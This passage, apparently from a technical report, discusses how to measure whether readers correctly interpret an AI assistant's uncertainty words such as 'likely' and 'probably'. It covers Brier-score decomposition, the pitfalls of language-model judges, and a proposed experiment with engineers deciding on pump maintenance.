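Readers can also score lower than 0.24 if they use information besides the word. Suppose they forecast 90% for the right answers and 65% for the wrong ones. Their average is again 80%, but their score is 0.175. Since every message contained the same "likely", they must have used the rest of the text or their own knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones.

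The Brier score does not account for how much harm a mistake does. Suppose operators read a 60% chance that a pump won't fail as 80%, and so leave 100 such pumps running. If each failure loses ten hours, the misreading does no harm, because leaving the pumps running loses 400 hours and so does opening them all. If each failure loses sixteen hours, leaving them running loses 640 hours, while opening them all still loses 400. The operators' 80% forecasts score 0.28 in both cases.

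### Dividing the error

The 20-point gap may be the model's fault or the reader's. To divide it, the tester needs to know what probability the word was meant to stand for. If the vendor has a lexicon, the figure is there. If the system calculates a number before choosing a phrase, that number will do. The gap then splits into two parts that add up:

$$\underbrace{\text{read}-\text{right}}_{\text{whole gap}}=\underbrace{(\text{meant}-\text{right})}_{\text{model's use}}+\underbrace{(\text{read}-\text{meant})}_{\text{reader's interpretation}}$$

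With 60% right and readers at 80%, the division depends on the middle figure:

| "Likely" was meant to stand for | Error in the model's use | Error in the reader's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | +20 points |
| 70% | +10 points | +10 points |
| 80% | +20 points | 0 points |
| 90% | +30 points | −10 points |

The Brier score is 0.28 in every row, so the vendor can't use it to decide what to repair. If the word was meant to stand for 60%, printing "60%" beside it may be enough. If it was meant to stand for 80%, readers understood it correctly and the model's confidence needs correcting. In the last row, readers have discounted an overconfident model, and teaching them the official meaning would raise their forecasts to 90% and worsen their score to 0.33.

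The errors should be added in points, without squaring them first. In the row for 70%, squaring each ten-point error gives 0.01, so the two squares add up to only half of the 0.04. The other half arises because both errors are in the same direction, so it can't be attributed to either side alone.

Running the translation test and the forecast test on the same people separates how they understand a word from what they expect to happen. Suppose "likely" was meant to stand for 70%, and readers say that the assistant means 70% but forecast 80% themselves. They have understood the word, but something else, perhaps a long explanation, has raised their expectations, so a clearer definition of "likely" wouldn't help them.

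Many models choose words for uncertainty without a lexicon or an underlying number. For these models, a tester can take the middle figure in a translation test from what the plant's own engineers say the word means. The model's part then shows how far its usage departs from theirs. Marker internal confidence could also supply the middle figure, but the model's part would then include any gap between how consistent its answers are and how often they are right.

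### When a language model stands in for the reader

Several results described earlier, including the faithfulness scores (cMFG) and the comparison of 80 models, rely on a language model to judge how confident a text sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) put the cost of this shortcut at about three dollars for scoring answers to a whole benchmark with GPT-5.

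A judge's scores depend heavily on its instructions. For the MetaFaith study, Liu and colleagues tested seven models as judges with several prompts. They inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared each judge's scores with the average human rating of the hedge. The best combination of model and prompt reached a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.21 for an earlier study's scoring method. People had rated only the hedges, so this check can't show whether the judge responds to the rest of an answer as people do.

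Tao and colleagues had four models write answers at five levels of confidence. Five people then rated the confidence expressed by each of 10,000 whole sentences, from 0 to 100. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly for the confidence a sentence expressed, its mean squared error against the average human ratings was 183, or a typical error of about 14 points. GPT-5-mini, using a prompt like those in the faithfulness studies, was typically off by about 20 points, and a small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7. The engineer's thresholds for her two pumps are 20 points apart, so GPT-5-mini could mistake a phrase that means "run it" for one that means "open it".

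The human ratings in this comparison vary less than those of real readers would. Tao and colleagues began with 50,000 ratings. For each level of confidence, they kept only those within one standard deviation of the average among workers who had followed the instructions, which left 12,762. This screening removed some careless ratings, but also ratings from people who honestly read a phrase differently. The benchmark therefore measures how close a judge comes to the readers who agree with one another, but a vendor also needs to know how the others read a phrase.

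The correlation of 0.85 for Yeh and colleagues' panel of models, described earlier, comes from the same benchmark. The panel's prompt included human ratings from Tao and colleagues' data, so the models were given something close to the answers. Correlation also misses constant errors. If readers put three phrases at 40, 60 and 80, and a judge puts them at 60, 80 and 100, the correlation is perfect even though every reading is 20 points too high.

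Comparing a judge with an average of several people also makes it look better than it is. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that a model's ratings of answers for helpfulness and technicality agreed with the average of three human scores better than the people agreed with one another. It attributes this to averaging, which smooths out individual noise. If any two readers' ratings correlate at 0.4, a fourth reader's ratings will correlate at about 0.52 with the average of the other three. A judge that also correlates at 0.52 with that average has done no better than one more person, so a fair check compares the judge with a person whose ratings the tester left out of the average.

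The more serious objection is that a model used as a judge may interpret a word as the writer does, but not as the operator does. Suppose an assistant writes "likely" when its answers are right 85% of the time, and a judge trained on much the same text also puts "likely" at 85%, so the wording looks calibrated. If the engineers take "likely" to mean 65%, they will open twenty-hour pumps they should leave running and lose an hour on each. The checks above can't rule this out, because they compare judges with paid online raters or survey respondents, not with the people who use a particular system.

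Belem and colleagues found a related fault when they gave ten language models their translation test. Seven gave human-like numbers on average. But when the researchers used statements that readers could verify, half of them true and half false, the models' estimates of the speaker's belief depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was true. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists found something "probable". One headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change, while the other said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccination and autism.

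A judge with this habit can make an uninformative signal look informative. Suppose an assistant writes "likely" on ten right answers and ten wrong ones. Readers who don't know the answers give each one a 70% chance of being right, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. A judge that can answer the questions itself might give the right ones 75% and the wrong ones 60%, which produces an AUROC of 1 that reflects the judge's own knowledge of the questions.

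*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* found that wording separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated numbers do. The finding is weakened because the judge that rated the wording, Llama 4 Maverick, saw each question and the model's step-by-step explanation, so it may have spotted some of the errors itself. The researchers tested the judge on sentences that nobody could verify, and checked only whether its numbers followed the order of 13 hedges. They did notice that it gave low confidence to small models' badly formatted replies, many of which were wrong, which made those models look better at signalling doubt.

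Some evidence does support using model judges. Liu and Cohan's judge read common phrases much as people do on average, and Band and colleagues' training on simulated readers also helped human readers. Judges are good enough to screen out poor wording before a test with people. Before relying on one, a tester can put the same hedge around a right answer and a wrong answer and check that the judge's score stays the same.

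### A test plan for the pump assistant

Suppose a vendor sells the engineer's assistant to several plants. When the assistant reports that a bearing is sound, it adds one of three phrases: "almost certainly (90–99%)", "probably (60–80%)" or "about an even chance (45–55%)". The vendor wants to know whether engineers understand the phrases.

The vendor runs the assistant on records of past bearings until each phrase has come up 80 times, enough to estimate how often it is right to within about ten points. If the rates are 95%, 70% and 50%, the vendor then draws 20 test cases for each phrase, with 19, 14 and 10 sound bearings. All the bearings must have stayed in service, because a replaced bearing has no known outcome. The test uses equal numbers because engineers might otherwise see only a handful of the doubtful phrases. As a result, the hours saved in the test don't predict the hours saved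 at a plant.

The vendor randomly assigns engineers to four groups. One group sees messages with no signal. The other three see the same 60 phrases, matched to the bearings in different ways. In the "own" group, the phrases stay where the assistant put them. In the "random" group, the vendor shuffles them. In the "perfect" group, the vendor uses the known outcomes to give the 40 stronger phrases to sound bearings and the even-chance phrases to the 17 faulty bearings and the other three sound ones.

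Each engineer decides whether to leave each of 30 ten-hour pumps and 30 twenty-hour pumps running or to open it. Opening a pump takes four hours. There are only two choices so that each kind of pump has one clear threshold, 60% for the ten-hour pumps and 80% for the twenty-hour pumps. Responses to "probably" are the most informative, because the phrase calls for leaving a ten-hour pump running but opening a twenty-hour pump. Someone who treats each phrase as a fixed instruction will do the same with both. The vendor varies which bearing goes with which pump from one person to the next, so that no pump always gets the easy cases.

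The table gives the average hours lost by someone who takes the printed ranges at face value. For the group with no signal, the figure is for someone who knows that 43 of the 60 bearings are sound.

| Group | Ten-hour pumps | Twenty-hour pumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 85 | 120 | 205 |
| Random | 97 | 137 | 233 |
| Own | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| Perfect | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The group with no signal shows whether the phrases add anything to the readings, which every group sees. The random group shows whether people have merely become more cautious, since it sees as many doubtful phrases as the own group. The perfect group shows how much engineers could gain from these phrases if the assistant's estimates were much better. If even this group gains nothing, the phrases don't work. If it gains and the own group doesn't, the vendor should improve the estimates.

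All messages should be about the same length, with a neutral sentence in place of any missing phrase, because longer text raises readers' confidence. Poelitz and colleagues kept their three versions with added descriptions within about two words of one another on average. Participants should not learn any outcomes until the end, because feedback would teach the random group to ignore the phrases, and the test measures what the phrases convey to people who haven't yet learned from results. The vendor must then tell the random and perfect groups that it moved the phrases, so that they don't apply a false lesson at work.

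The plan needs 240 engineers, 60 in each group, from plants that use such pumps. Online volunteers would be easier to find, but they would have different expectations about bearings, and whether a signal is understood depends on who receives it. The sample size is based on a guess about how much results vary between people. Opening every pump loses 240 hours and leaving every pump running loses about 255, so a standard deviation of 35 hours between people seems plausible. The difference between two groups would then have a standard error of about 6 hours.

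A pilot with 20 engineers should replace that guess with a measurement and check whether people notice the phrases. In a pilot by Wintle and colleagues, only four of twelve people reported noticing the tooltip, and the researchers added instructions before the main study.

**Measures.** The main measure is hours lost, because that is what the phrases are for. The others explain the result:

- the shares of sound and faulty bearings that people leave running
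- how often "probably" leads to different decisions on the two pumps
- the Brier score of forecasts and the division of the error
- the number that people attach to each phrase

The engineers decide about the pump first and then give a probability, but only in every third case, because asking for one before each decision might make them reason more carefully than they would at work. The translation questions come last, with the ranges removed, because colleagues often repeat a word without its number. A few practice questions with obvious answers can identify people who aren't paying attention. The vendor shouldn't exclude anyone for interpreting a phrase unusually.

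To pass, the own group must lose at least 20 fewer hours than the group with no signal and at least 20 fewer than the random group. Twenty hours, or 20 minutes per decision, is half of the 40 that a perfect reader would gain over the best decisions without a signal. A useless signal would almost never show such a gain over no signal by luck, while one with a true gain of 30 hours would show it about 94 times in 100. At least 70% of the engineers' best estimates in the translation test must also fall inside the official ranges. Wintle and colleagues' readers managed 59% with words alone and 82% with the range beside them, and these engineers will have seen the ranges an hour earlier. The vendor should write down both pass marks before it sees any results.

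**Repeats.** After four weeks, the own group and the group with no signal return for 60 new cases, half bearings and half seals. Li and Steyvers found large gains within nine minutes, and the delay shows whether such an understanding lasts. The vendor applies the 20-hour mark again. Thirty people in each group would have been nearly enough for the first session, but with 60 the comparison is still useful if a quarter drop out before the second. The vendor should also calculate the gap between forecasts and outcomes separately for seals, since a model's "probably" may be right less often there. Another 60 engineers, who have never used the assistant, translate the phrases from handover notes that quote them without the ranges. The vendor compares their results with the 59% for words alone, because the 70% mark would be unfair to them.

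After each update, the vendor first runs the new version on the 240 archived cases, which requires no engineers. It repeats the first session if any phrase's success rate has moved by more than ten points, about the smallest change that 80 cases can reveal, or if the explanations have become noticeably longer. Longer explanations may lead engineers to take "probably" to mean a higher chance of success, even when the assistant is right just as often.
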